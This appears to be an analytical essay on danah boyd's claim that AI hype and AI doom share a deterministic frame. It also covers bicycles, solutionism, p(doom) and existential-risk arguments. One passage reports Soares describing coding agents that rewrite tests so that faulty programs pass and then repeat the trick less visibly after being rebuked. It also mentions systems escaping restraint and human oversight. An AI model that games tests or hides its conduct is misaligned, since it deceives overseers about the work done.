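# danah boyd's argument that AI hype and AI doom share a deterministic frame

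## Who danah boyd is and what technological determinism means

danah boyd (the lower case is deliberate) is an American scholar of technology and society and a professor of communication at Cornell University. Since 2023 boyd has argued that the people who promise an AI utopia and the people who foresee an AI disaster are making the same mistake: both talk as if the technology itself settles what happens to everyone else. Scholars call this mistake technological determinism, and they were arguing about it decades before ChatGPT. boyd came to it by way of teenagers.

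She studied computer science, retrained under anthropologists, and began her research on young people just as social media took off. She told Hendrix (2026), in *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census*, that she had been a teenager who loved the internet and wanted to know what had become of it once everybody else arrived. While still a graduate student, she oversaw the research for a task force on internet safety. Politicians mostly wanted to hear about predators on social media sites, but by boyd's account in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026), the studies showed that the biggest risk came from predators who used dating apps to meet single mothers and so reach their children. Richard Blumenthal, then attorney general of Connecticut, told her to find different data. In *KOSA isn’t designed to help kids* (2024), a blog post against a child-safety bill, she says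 she has spent almost twenty years trying to get across the message that the internet "mirrors and magnifies the good, bad, and ugly".

In 2013 boyd founded Data & Society, a research institute that she led for most of its first decade and now advises. In 2016 she started a project on what makes people accept data as legitimate, which took her into the US Census Bureau. *A Sociology of Dragons* (boyd and Doyuran, 2025) describes her as having spent four years "embedded" there. Her resulting book, *Data Are Made, Not Found* (2026), draws on observation of and interviews with hundreds of the civil servants who produced the 2020 count. The title fairly summarizes how she approaches technical systems generally, as things people make under a budget, a deadline and pressure from others.

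For most of this time she worked at Microsoft Research. She had been there almost sixteen years when she announced her next job in *I'm joining the Cornell faculty!* (2024), and she moved in 2025. Data & Society's profile, *danah boyd*, still lists the Microsoft post, but the more recent Computer History Museum profile, *danah boyd*, does not, and by October 2026 boyd was writing about her work in tech in the past tense. The post matters because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and it employed boyd when she began making her argument about AI. People have called her a sellout and a corporate shill, mainly over her work on children. On AI, at least, it's hard to say how the conflict of interest would bias her. She asks people to stop worrying about an AI disaster, which would help Microsoft, and to stop believing that AI is the future, which would hurt it.

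### Three claims under one name

In a March 2025 talk, *We Need an Interventionist Mindset*, boyd summarizes determinism as "if X, then Y". She traces the idea to the centuries when theologians struggled with the existence of God and many philosophers gave up on free will. She also sees it in engineers, who want a light to come on every time somebody flicks the switch. That expectation is reasonable for a switch but causes trouble when people apply it to a society.

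People use the word "determinism" for at least three different claims. Someone who says that AI is coming whether you like it or not is claiming *inevitable arrival*. Someone who says that AI will eliminate office work wherever it is used, whatever the law or the unions do, is claiming *fixed effects*. Someone who says that AI will be a major force shaping office work, alongside interest rates, tax law and management fashion, is claiming only *strong influence*.

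Most scholars in science and technology studies, the field boyd draws on, reject the claims that technologies arrive inevitably and have fixed effects. They accept that technology has a strong influence, but don't count that as determinism. In *Techno-legal Solutionism*, Angel and boyd (2024) quote a standard statement of this position from Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, who describe changing technology as "only one factor among many others", such as politics, economics and culture. Angel and boyd don't think technologies are neutral, either. A design influences what people do by making some actions easy and others awkward (the field calls these possibilities "affordances"). But the same device can have different effects in two places, because people receive it differently and build different habits around it. *Nerd Harder* (2025), a later study of child-safety laws, also holds that designs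 influence outcomes but do not determine them.

Technological determinism in the strict sense is the claim that a technology by itself fixes its effects on society. boyd has a separate name for talk of a technology's inevitable arrival. She calls it inevitability rhetoric, meaning talk that presents one future as certain and so discourages people from choosing another. She usually attacks the two together, and they often occur together in the technology industry, but neither implies the other. A biologist might say that a certain engineered mosquito would wipe out its species wherever anyone released it. That is a strong claim of fixed effects, but the biologist may be making it to stop the release. Someone else could think that smartphones were bound to arrive sooner or later, but that families could decide what smartphones did to family dinners.

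The talk also blurs whether an AI system's outputs are predictable with whether its effects on society are. boyd points out that generative AI systems are non-deterministic by design, since their output is "probabilistic at every turn", and she finds it odd that the people who build them describe their social role in deterministic terms. This is ironic but not much of an argument, because unpredictable outputs can have predictable effects. A casino's annual profit is predictable even though each roll of its dice is random. Her case therefore has to rest on what she says about societies.

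### The bicycle

Her claims about societies come largely from a field called the social construction of technology. Its scholars study the early history of familiar objects and look at what different people wanted from them. The best-known case is the bicycle, which boyd uses constantly. She told Doyuran that she had put a bicycle joke into a lecture partly to see who in the room knew the literature, and she complained that *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media, treats the bicycle as something that could only have had one design.

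The bicycle could have taken several forms. Today's standard bicycle has two wheels of the same size and a seat in the middle, and the rider faces forward. In the nineteenth century none of this was settled. Makers sold high-wheelers, with an enormous front wheel and a tiny back one, alongside tricycles and lower, safer designs. People also disagreed about what a bicycle was for. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeler as a fast sporting machine and enjoyed the danger, while people who wanted to cross town in a long skirt found it too dangerous to be useful. Scholars call this openness "interpretive flexibility". Makers, riders and investors competed over the design until one form won and the others became curiosities, an end point scholars call "closure". As boyd stresses, alternatives can survive closure, as the tricycle has, but people judge them against the winning design.

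boyd applies this to AI in a fairly direct way. In 2025 she judged that AI was still in its period of interpretive flexibility, and that technology companies and their investors had every incentive to end it on their own terms. Predictions are one of the tools. In an interview for the podcast AI for All Tomorrows, recorded shortly before the move to Cornell, she described how it works. A company announces that it knows what the future looks like. Customers and other firms conclude that they had better get on board, and by getting on board they help to produce the future the company announced. She hears "both good and bad inevitability frames all over the place", and thinks both give power to whoever seems to know what's coming.

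Her other example in that interview is weaker. She says VHS beat a clearly better video format because people with money and power backed it. (She calls the losing format Blu-ray but evidently means Betamax.) But early VHS tapes also recorded for longer, which gave people a good reason to buy them.

The history of the bicycle shows that nobody could have predicted the winning design from the technology of 1870. It doesn't show that any design at all could have won, since gravity limits which designs work, or that nothing like a bicycle would have appeared if its early makers had gone into some other business. boyd also grants that closure can be useful, because once there is a standard bicycle, factories can make cheap ones and more people can ride. The history mostly undermines inevitable arrival, meaning the claim that *this particular version* had to arrive. It is weaker evidence against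 fixed effects, because many of a design's consequences may become predictable once it has won and spread. Arguing against that requires evidence about what happened after closure, and boyd's evidence of that kind comes from teenagers.

### Solutionism

If technology determines what happens to society, then the right technology should be able to solve society's problems. Solutionism is the belief that a technology, or a law about technology, can settle a social problem for good. Angel and boyd trace it to 1967, when the physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed "technological fixes" as shortcuts around social problems, or at least as ways of shrinking them. Critics hated the idea, and in 2013 the writer Evgeny Morozov attacked what he called technological solutionism. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen embraced much the same outlook under the more positive name of techno-optimism. boyd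 adds that the company selling the solution also gets to define the problem, and defines it as one that its product can solve.

Angel, then a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Washington, and boyd applied this criticism of the technology industry to the industry's opponents. They criticized the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that two US senators introduced in 2022. One of them, Richard Blumenthal, had once asked boyd for different data. The December 2023 version would have imposed a "duty of care" on social media platforms, requiring them to take "reasonable measures" in their design and operation to prevent and mitigate a list of harms to minors, including depression, eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and bullying.

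Angel and boyd accept rules about particular features, such as a limit on videos that play automatically, and compare them to ordinary product safety. They object to making a company liable for harms that have many causes and that experts have been trying to reduce for decades, with mixed success. As an example, boyd says that schools have every incentive to stop bullying and asks whether they have figured it out. A law that imposes such liability assumes that bad design caused the harm and that better design will end it. Angel and boyd call this assumption "techno-legal solutionism" and count it as determinism, even though the people who hold it see themselves as taking on the technology companies.

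This may be unfair to the senators. The bill's words "reasonable measures" and "mitigate" sound more like strong influence than fixed effects. You can believe that Instagram is one of a dozen causes of teenage depression and still want Congress to reduce its effect. Angel and boyd's partial answer is that rules about design must "adhere closely to causality", and they doubt that anyone can measure what a design change does to something as complex as adolescent misery. That objection to the bill is serious and may well be right, but it is about measurement, and someone could accept all of it without believing that the bill's supporters are determinists. The charge of determinism is easy to make against anyone who blames a technology for something, but it is correct only if the person thinks the other causes don't matter.

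### Boosters and doomers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a loud public argument about AI followed. Some people expected AI to bring enormous wealth and scientific progress and wanted it soon; the most impatient called themselves accelerationists. Others expected catastrophe, and many of them wanted to slow the work down or stop it. They worried mainly about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The two sides were nicknamed "boosters" and "doomers". Both names are often insults, implying that boosters are salesmen and doomers are cranks, and many people given these labels would describe their views quite differently. ("AI risk advocates" is a more neutral term for people who publicly argue that existential risk from AI is serious and call for action.) Ethan Zuckerman was kinder than most in a magazine article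 that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center publicised in January 2024. He thought that doomers and accelerationists alike "sincerely believe they are proposing courses of action" that could affect countless people.

Others doubt this sincerity. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast episode with the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, Duran (2026) asks whether the story of a superintelligence that will save or destroy humanity is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and power. boyd shares the suspicion about who benefits, but her objection to determinism is separate and doesn't depend on anyone lying.

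The argument also has roots older than the quarrel. In *Situating methods in the magic of Big Data and AI* (2018), an article about method, the anthropologist M. C. Elish and boyd wanted to free machine learning from "hype and fear cycles". They had posted the preprint in September 2017, five years before ChatGPT. They argued that people had come to regard data-driven systems as a sort of magic and had stopped asking how anyone arrived at the results. They proposed thinking of machine learning as a kind of computational ethnography, in which the analyst, like an anthropologist doing fieldwork, has to account for the position from which she made her observations. Their complaint was about blind faith in what the systems can do now, which differs from the later charge that people treat the future as settled, but they were already pairing hype with fear and were impatient with both.

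In a November 2024 conversation with Doyuran, boyd said that she had "always loathed hype and fear cycles with a passion", and that hype from technologists was easy to be upset about. She was more bothered that many of her fellow academics, "dear friends even", had adopted a logic of determinism and inevitability as thorough as anything she had heard from the technology industry in decades.

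## The claim that optimists and pessimists about AI reason alike

boyd began working out this complaint in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, in a blog post about jobs called *Deskilling on the Job*. She divided the people arguing about the future of work into two camps. Camp Automation expects machines to take most jobs. Its progressive members want a universal basic income so that people can survive without work, though by boyd's account most of the camp just panics. Camp Augmentation expects people to go on working, with machines changing what they do. boyd placed herself much nearer to Camp Augmentation, because people have dreamed of full automation many times before and have mostly ended up working alongside the machines.

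The rest of boyd's post is about what automation does to workers. When US regulators accepted autopilots in the 1970s, they kept two pilots in the cockpit to take over if something went wrong. boyd worries that pilots get worse at flying when they spend their careers watching a machine, and so are least prepared when they have to take over. She also asks how anybody will become a senior lawyer if software takes over the dull work that firms give to junior ones.

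Near the end, she says she worries that people chasing efficiency will turn AI against their own workers. She says she is not worried about "the coming dawn of the Terminator", but she gives no reason for dismissing that danger, so the remark shows little beyond her priorities. She did not call anyone a determinist until nine months later.

### Both sides say "if x, then y"

In January 2024 boyd returned from a three-month sabbatical, spent mostly offline, and felt that she had landed on "an alien planet" of utopian and dystopian talk. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024), the essay she wrote in response, is her fullest statement of the claim that the two sides reason alike. Without the jokes, it goes roughly like this:

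1. Promoters and critics of AI both say "if x, then y": build this technology, and this outcome will follow.
2. Funders, investors and the media reward people for talking with that kind of certainty, whichever side they are on.
3. Certainty drives people into camps that distrust each other, and it hides how much the outcome depends on what people do.
4. Certainty therefore gets in the way of studying what AI is actually changing.

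danah boyd objects to the certainty of both the optimists and the pessimists. She doesn't say that either side has the future wrong, and she finds herself "nodding along because both the best case and worst case scenarios could happen". The essay therefore isn't evidence that a disaster is unlikely.

To show that the sides are alike, boyd imagines one person saying that building social media will make the world more connected and another saying that it will destroy democracy. Each statement names one cause and one result and leaves out everything in between. But "If you drink bleach, you will get sick" has the same form and is good advice, so the form alone isn't a flaw. The statement about democracy is a mistake only if the speaker has ignored other causes, such as party politics or the collapse of local newspapers, and you can't tell that from one sentence.

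boyd argues that incentives reward certainty on both sides. She says venture capitalists and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research, both want to hear certainty in a pitch. Critics who sound equally certain please their own funders and write more exciting opinion pieces. In her view, though, the promoters usually have more money and power, and they tend to dismiss critics as clueless and leave them off guest lists. boyd gives no examples, but she has presumably seen this firsthand, since she told Doyuran that the institute she ran constantly had to beg for funding.

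If funders pay for certainty, people will sound more certain than they are, so a pitch or an op-ed is poor evidence of what its author thinks. boyd makes a decent case that optimists and pessimists talk alike, but showing that they reason alike would take other evidence, such as their private forecasts.

As for the harm to research, boyd saw "very little scaffolding" outside the sciences for checking whether the predicted disruptions were happening. That was probably true, but there are explanations other than determinism. ChatGPT was only fourteen months old, studies are slow, and the AI companies held most of the data on how people used their products. Certainty can also motivate measurement, since someone who is sure that AI will wipe out office jobs would want data that shows it.

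### Missions that never flew

boyd has some sympathy for confident talk about the future, and she explains why with a word she borrows from Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi (2015), in *The greatest missions never flown*. A "projectory" is a planned future that a technical community projects from its present work and organizes itself around. Messeri and Vertesi looked at two big NASA missions that people had been proposing and putting off since the 1960s. Neither mission had flown. Both had powerful effects anyway, because planetary scientists assumed that the missions were where everything was heading and directed their current work towards them.

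A projectory is useful to a space mission team because funding comes and goes, and a shared belief that the mission will happen helps people cooperate and put up with the uncertainty. boyd says that "a lot of creativity comes from delusional thinking", and she thinks she tolerates it better than many social critics do. She worries when nobody can restrain the delusion. NASA has to stay within a budget and answer to politicians. In her view, the major AI companies face fewer limits of that kind, and outsiders can most easily restrain a company by damaging its reputation. So people who want to push back against AI have created their own projectories, which she describes as "daaaaaark". Many of these people, she adds, are AI researchers and developers.

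The comparison with planetary scientists, who wanted their missions to fly, fits the companies better than their opponents. Someone who describes an AI catastrophe to prevent it is organizing people around a future they hope never comes, and if the effort succeeds, the description will turn out to be false. boyd recognizes that projectories can mobilize people against a future, but she mostly treats the pessimistic ones as part of a competition to control the story.

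The NASA missions are also a problem for boyd's account of how predictions work, in which a company announces a future and its customers help bring it about. A whole scientific community believed in a future for decades, and it didn't arrive. boyd told AI for All Tomorrows that before the AI boom, the technology industry was also betting on cryptocurrencies and the metaverse, a virtual world where everybody was supposed to spend their time. One company changed its name to show its commitment to the metaverse. The public rejected the metaverse, except perhaps for gaming, and backed away from cryptocurrencies after a series of frauds. These cases are good evidence that an announced future isn't inevitable, but also that announcing one has less power over people than boyd fears.

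### Whom boyd is accusing

When boyd discussed her 2014 book on teenagers and social media with the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, she was already complaining that "both zealots and critics" put technology at the center of everything. The critics she means have varied since then.

In boyd's January 2024 essay, the pessimists are "tech critics", including academics, journalists and advocates. She discusses whether programmers are obsolete, whether language models will destroy journalism and democracy, and whether AI will solve cancer, but she doesn't mention extinction. Two passages come close to describing the people who warn about it. Her remark about AI researchers with dark projectories fits the scientists who spent 2023 warning of extinction better than it fits most other people. She also says that many determinists "believe themselves to be hyper rational", which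 may be a dig at the rationalists, an online community where much of the worry about AI extinction grew up. But she names neither group and leaves it to the reader to apply her argument to them.

In *Degradation, Legitimacy Threats, and Isolation* (March 2024), boyd wrote that "the techlash tends to be just as deterministic as the tech sector itself". The techlash, the public turn against big technology companies, was well under way before most people had heard of language models.

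In November 2024 boyd took the complaint to other scholars, in a lecture in Edinburgh. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Here Be Dragons* (2024) advertised it as a talk on "responsible AI". In her interview with Doyuran right after the lecture, she said she wanted her fellow academics to notice that they too were being "enrolled in the AI inevitability narrative", and to be critical without being deterministic. She compared good criticism to a Rubik's cube, which isn't solved by lining up one face. Scholars in her field mostly worry about issues like surveillance, labor and discrimination, so she was not mainly criticizing people who expect AI to kill everyone.

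In the March 2025 talk, boyd also thinks critics help the industry when they repeat its determinism, "even to argue that everything is bad", because they make other futures less likely. This could happen if a critic announces that AI will replace journalists, and newspaper owners believe it and hurry to buy AI before their competitors do. But a confident warning can also hurt an industry. Opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s were often very confident, and their warnings did little to help sell reactors.

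In the podcast interview three months later, boyd describes the two sides as people who are "all in" and people who want "serious abolition". The charge of believing in inevitability fits abolitionists poorly, since there is no point in campaigning against something you can't stop. boyd expects the reality to be "somewhere in between", which is also a forecast. She had also grown more suspicious of the companies. In January 2024 she found it fascinating that people in AI were begging for regulation "from a seemingly sincere place". By June 2025 she was calling such requests a nineteenth-century playbook for keeping out competitors.

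The abstract for boyd's June 2026 lecture in Oxford, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dreaming of a Networked World* (2026), describes early internet enthusiasts, including her younger self, as hopeful and naive. They watched what teenagers, hobbyists and activists did online and missed how the rich and powerful were limiting which futures were possible. "Sociotechnical futures are never inevitable", she writes, and whether AI is mainly a benevolent or a malignant force "depends on choices we make today". By then she was less concerned with deterministic reasoning itself than with the people who profit from it. According to boyd (2026), in *New Paper Alert*, the lecture also drew on themes from a paper she had just co-written on "decoys", debates that distract people from who is gaining money and power.

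### The missing names

The January 2024 essay doesn't quote any determinists, so its charge is hard to check and may be aimed at a view nobody holds. The best defense of boyd is that other researchers have looked for real determinists.

Studies have found deterministic thinking among some promoters of AI and some pessimists. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses essays by the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that both present artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can) as historically inevitable and their own firms as indispensable to making it go well. Among pessimists, *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns for a global "off-switch" for the development of superintelligence. It attributes to MIRI a determinism "of impending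 doom", in which only political will and unprecedented global cooperation could mitigate the threat.

The same study also finds determinism at DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded, even though DAIR explicitly argues against deterministic stories about AI. The finding rests on DAIR's view that existing institutions and funding steer AI towards reinforcing existing hierarchies. If that is determinism, the word covers anyone who thinks a strong force is pushing AI in a bad direction, and boyd's Oxford abstract would probably qualify.

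*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two scholarly scenarios in which AI gradually leads to catastrophe, one of them by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Although the scenarios refer to economics, politics and other parts of society, the paper calls them "essentially technologically deterministic" because they show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is the kind of missing cause that boyd has in mind, and readers can check the scenarios for it. The paper also credits deterministic thinking with some uses, such as drawing attention to the physical and energy limits that future AI systems will almost certainly face.

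The two sides may sound alike for a simpler reason. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that you have to think AGI will transform society before you can ask whether it will help or harm humanity. The study calls people who think so "transformationalists", whether they are cheerful or terrified about it. Their real opponents are skeptics, who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Optimists and pessimists do share a premise, then, but sharing a premise isn't a mistake. A ski resort and a highway department may both expect heavy snow, and their agreement is no reason to doubt the forecast. boyd could fairly reply that snow falls whatever people say about it, whereas people have to build AI, and may build it faster if they think somebody else is about to. That is a good reason to be careful with predictions, but it doesn't make this one false.

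### boyd's own predictions

The other objection is that boyd also reasons deterministically. Laura Hilliger (2023), who writes about education and AI, replied to the post on jobs within three weeks, in *“Deskilling” and AI as a Tool*. Hilliger said that they were in the same camp and that the disagreement was minor, but couldn't follow the logic of "we will have no highly skilled people anymore". Hilliger argues that technology changes which skills people need. Lamplighters are gone, for example, and Hilliger says nobody misses their expertise. Hilliger expects the pilots of the future to be people who can troubleshoot the machine and still land the plane.

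Hilliger puts the sentence about highly skilled people in quotation marks, but boyd didn't write it. Her post ends by asking how to ensure that there *are* highly skilled people, and most of what it says about the future is in the form of similar questions. The lamplighters aren't a great comparison either, because a pilot needs the old skill when the new machine fails, while no emergency requires a lamplighter.

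Hilliger has a stronger objection to boyd's main example. In 2009 Captain Chesley Sullenberger lost his engines over New York, refused advice to glide to an airport and landed safely on the Hudson River. boyd notes that he also trained other pilots to handle emergencies, and calls him "an anomaly". Hilliger replies that extreme cases aren't representative and that other people could have landed that plane. One exceptional pilot isn't evidence that ordinary pilots have got worse, and boyd offers no measurements of them. She asserts the decline in a plain "if x, then y" form: "When highly trained professionals now babysit machines, they lose their skills."

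In the interview with Doyuran, where she wants scholars to give up determinism, boyd also says that Donald Trump's deregulation, combined with the growth of data centers, is "bound to be devastating" for the climate. According to the introduction to the interview, published seven months later, nearly everything she foresaw about technology under Trump had come true. Societies seem predictable enough, some of the time, for a well-informed person to say what will happen and be right.

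The best defence is that people use "will" loosely, and that boyd's more careful statements show what she means. On the podcast she said that current political and economic arrangements make a toxic future "far easier to come to" than a joyful one, which is a claim about likelihood and leaves room for people to change those arrangements. Shortly afterwards she said that "things are going to get toxic". It would be unfair to call her a determinist for the second remark when she had just made the first. But a journalist who writes that AI will destroy democracy, or a researcher who says that it will kill us, deserves the same charitable reading. Some of the people described as determinists in the January 2024 essay may only mean that these outcomes are probable.

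## Whether warnings of AI catastrophe are deterministic

boyd's January 2024 essay never mentioned extinction, but a paper from April 2026 discusses it directly. boyd wrote it with Janet Vertesi, who helped coin the word "projectory", and two other scholars, Alex Taylor and Benjamin Shestakofsky. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, argue that investors and AI companies are assembling a network of money, chips, data centers and political connections, which they call the "Project of AI". Public debates about the technology draw attention away from this network. The paper calls these debates decoys, and says that companies create some of them on purpose while well-meaning critics create others.

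The paper lists five decoys. The ontological decoy is the endless argument over what AI really is. The disruption decoy is the argument over how many jobs AI will take, which gives companies an excuse for ordinary restructuring and moving work abroad. The regulatory decoy is the effort to write rules for AI products, which big firms can turn to their own advantage. The other two, the inevitability decoy and the safety decoy, concern existential risk.

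The inevitability decoy is the industry's claim that the future it predicts is certain. People can keep believing the promise even as the date slips, much as believers in the second coming don't need to know the year. If the future is certain, a reckless investment looks necessary, and a town that objects to a data center seems only to be delaying that future. Talk of a race with China also encourages governments to help pay.

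The safety decoy builds on this. As the paper describes it, company leaders reason roughly as follows:

1. Artificial general intelligence is coming.
2. It could destroy humanity.
3. Somebody therefore has to invest in making it safe.
4. AI companies are the best people to do that.

Meanwhile, according to the paper, the same companies sell tools that increase inequality and damage the environment. Anthropic shows how the reasoning can help the industry. Most of its leaders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't doing enough about existential risk, and that fear led to the creation of another AI company.

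This fairly describes how some companies talk. But many people accept the second step and reject the fourth, and some of them also reject the first.

### Certain doom, conditional doom and probable doom

AI risk advocates don't seem to have answered boyd directly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that academics have paid far less attention to the critics' case than journalists have. The obvious reply is that only "doom is certain" leaves people nothing to do, unlike "doom is nearly certain if we build this" or "doom has a probability of 30%".

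Many AI researchers express the risk of catastrophe as a probability, which they call "p(doom)". The public learned of this in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted about it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

A number like that combines two probabilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at every mental task, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if somebody does. The chance of an AI catastrophe is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%. A treaty that halved the chance of building it, to 30%, would halve the risk to 15%. Safety research that halved the chance of catastrophe if it is built, to 25%, would also reduce the risk to 15%.

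Two people can also have the same p(doom) of 30% for different reasons. One may think superintelligence is certain to arrive and has a 30% chance of killing everyone, which is a belief in inevitable arrival. The other may think it has a 30% chance of arriving and is certain to kill everyone if it does, which is a belief in fixed effects.

Someone can give odds of an AI catastrophe and still think nobody can change them. An astronomer might give an asteroid a 30% chance of hitting the Earth only because she hasn't finished measuring its orbit. boyd's charge of determinism would be correct about anyone who thinks of AI this way. One test is to ask whether their estimate would fall if governments banned AI research.

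The decoys paper doesn't make these distinctions, which weakens one of its examples. It quotes a 2023 statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field consider the risks fictitious, said it would be delighted if they were right, and added that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". This is a policy for acting under uncertainty, and is no more deterministic than buying fire insurance. The statement may well be self-serving, but that wouldn't make it deterministic.

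### "If anyone builds it"

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, closely matches the form of boyd's "if x, then y". Soares, who runs MIRI, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, complained at Harvard in March 2026 that many people take the title to mean that we're doomed. "The book title starts with 'If,'" he said, according to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026). He calls himself an optimist. He wants to stop the development of superintelligence but is happy for people to keep self-driving cars, medical AI and even chatbots. His position is the same as that of the biologist who warns about the engineered mosquito.

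Still, the title does make an extreme claim of fixed effects. Scholars in boyd's field ask who builds a technology, under what laws and for whose benefit, and the word "anyone" implies that none of this matters.

Soares thinks so because nobody knows how to control what an AI system ends up pursuing. Developers train these systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and the training rewards something measurable that only roughly matches what the developers want. He compares this to evolution, which gave people a desire for sex that reliably led to children until people invented contraception. He also describes coding agents that, when told to fix a faulty program, rewrite the tests so that the program passes. When rebuked, an agent may apologize and then do it again in a way that is harder to spot. Even a careful company would face this problem. Soares expects a sufficiently capable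 system to improve itself until nobody could restrain it.

This argument may be wrong, but it gives a reason for setting social causes aside, which is different from forgetting about them. boyd's evidence that social causes matter comes from technologies such as bicycles, social media and autopilots, none of which can plan to get around a regulator. If a superintelligence could, we can learn little about it from their history. If AI systems instead keep depending for decades on the people who run power stations and repair data centers, laws and institutions still matter a great deal, and "everyone dies" is overconfident. This is probably the most important disagreement between boyd and the people she criticizes. The decoys paper doesn't address it, because the paper treats arguments about what AI can do as a distraction.

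Critics could also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of treating superintelligence as inevitable. A Lawfare review of their book notes their forecast that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", and at Harvard Soares compared AI to an oncoming train. But the forecast rests partly on company executives' stated plans to build superintelligence and the large profits they stand to make if they succeed. Vertesi and colleagues would accept most of these facts. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what the industry will do if nobody stops it, and they call on people to stop it.

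### Four ways to survive

Other writers on existential risk are much less certain than Soares. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a two-premise argument that sounds as deterministic as anything boyd has quoted: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The three philosophers then look for ways in which a premise could turn out to be false. They find four:

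- **Technical plateau:** scientists never work out how to build such systems.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** the systems' goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

Humanity dies only if all four survival stories fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne therefore estimate the chance that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply. Modest disagreements about each story can then produce large disagreements about the overall risk. If each story has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% each, it is about 66%, and at 90% each, it is 0.01%.

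The calculation directly includes what people decide to do. If every probability starts at 50% and the chance of a ban is raised to 75%, the risk halves to about 3%. The philosophers think a ban would be hard to get, since every country and company would be tempted to cheat. They suggest that an accident might help, though they say elsewhere that they don't support causing one. In one of their scenarios, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans anything, and ten years later a stronger system destroys humanity. This is close to the opposite of technological determinism, because the outcome depends on how frightened the public is in 2030.

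The numbers are illustrations, not measurements. The philosophers conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%, which follows only if you share their doubts about the four stories. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their objections to alignment make it less likely to succeed but don't prove that it will fail. They also accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, because there may be ways to survive that they haven't thought of. boyd could hardly object that the paper treats the future as settled, though she could still object that "humanity bans the research" treats eight billion people with conflicting interests as a single decision-maker.

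### Inevitability and the arms race

Some AI risk advocates were arguing against inevitability before boyd wrote her essay. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She discussed people who feared that someone would build a machine that could annihilate humanity, and who wanted to build a safer one first. She suggested that they also consider not building such machines at all, which she thought was basic and obvious. That she needed to write it down suggests that many people around her had taken the machine's arrival for granted, which gives boyd's argument some support.

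The journalist Garrison Lovely takes the risk of extinction seriously and made a case similar to boyd's in the *Guardian* in 2025. In the opening, which was republished in the newsletter Obsolete, Lovely disputes a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "technology happens because it is possible". Lovely argues that technology comes from deliberate human choices and that "no technology is inevitable, not even something as tempting as AGI". Keep the Future Human, an essay campaigning for global limits on AI, calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate".

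People who see the debate as two matching camps tend to miss that those who warn of catastrophe may also think it can be prevented. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, places Lovely among the "prophets" on one side of a misleading binary, opposite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and answers that "we are still driving the story". But the subtitle of Lovely's forthcoming book ends with "how to stop it".

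Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, thinks the idea of inevitability should be taken more seriously. In 2015 he argued that military and economic competition can make technological change nearly determined. When one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its rivals either adopt it too or lose their resources to that group, as Dafoe explained in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. After enough rounds, every remaining group uses the technology, whether or not it wanted to. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, so he has a stake in the question, but he was an academic when he first made the argument.

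Dafoe thinks that how far technology determines history depends on the scale at which you look, so he doesn't reject what historians of the bicycle say. Up close, makers and riders disagreed about wheels, and several outcomes were possible. Over a century or two, countries without railways and rifles did badly against countries that had them. The bicycle suits boyd's argument partly because no country's choice of bicycle design lost it a war.

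Dafoe is an unusual determinist because he explains outcomes mostly by competition and only a little by the technology itself. Rivals can sometimes agree to stop competing. Nearly every country has joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons, partly because armies found those weapons less useful than they had hoped, but AI would be harder to give up.

Vertesi and colleagues doubt that the companies are competing in the way they appear to be. They think talk of a race helps companies push their staff harder and raise their market value, while the supposed rivals invest in one another. They may be right, but companies can profit from talk of a race and still be in one. If the race is real, persuading people that the future is open won't be enough to slow it, because they would also need a way to make sure their rivals slowed down.

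### Three manifestos

The nearest thing to a test of boyd's claim is *The Stories We Govern By*, in which Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev found determinism both at MIRI and at its critic DAIR. They chose one text for each of three groups: MIRI's *The Problem* for people worried about existential risk, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for accelerationists, and DAIR's research philosophy for scholars who study the present harms of AI. They read each text for the future it imagines, the social groups and values it favors, the role it gives to science, and how much room it leaves for human agency.

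All three texts leave some room for people to change the future. MIRI relies on governments acting together, Andreessen on entrepreneurs and free markets, and DAIR on marginalized communities and grassroots organizing. Oldenburg and Papyshev still conclude that all three share a deterministic assumption, because each treats the future as fixed if "left unchecked or unaltered by their prescribed interventions".

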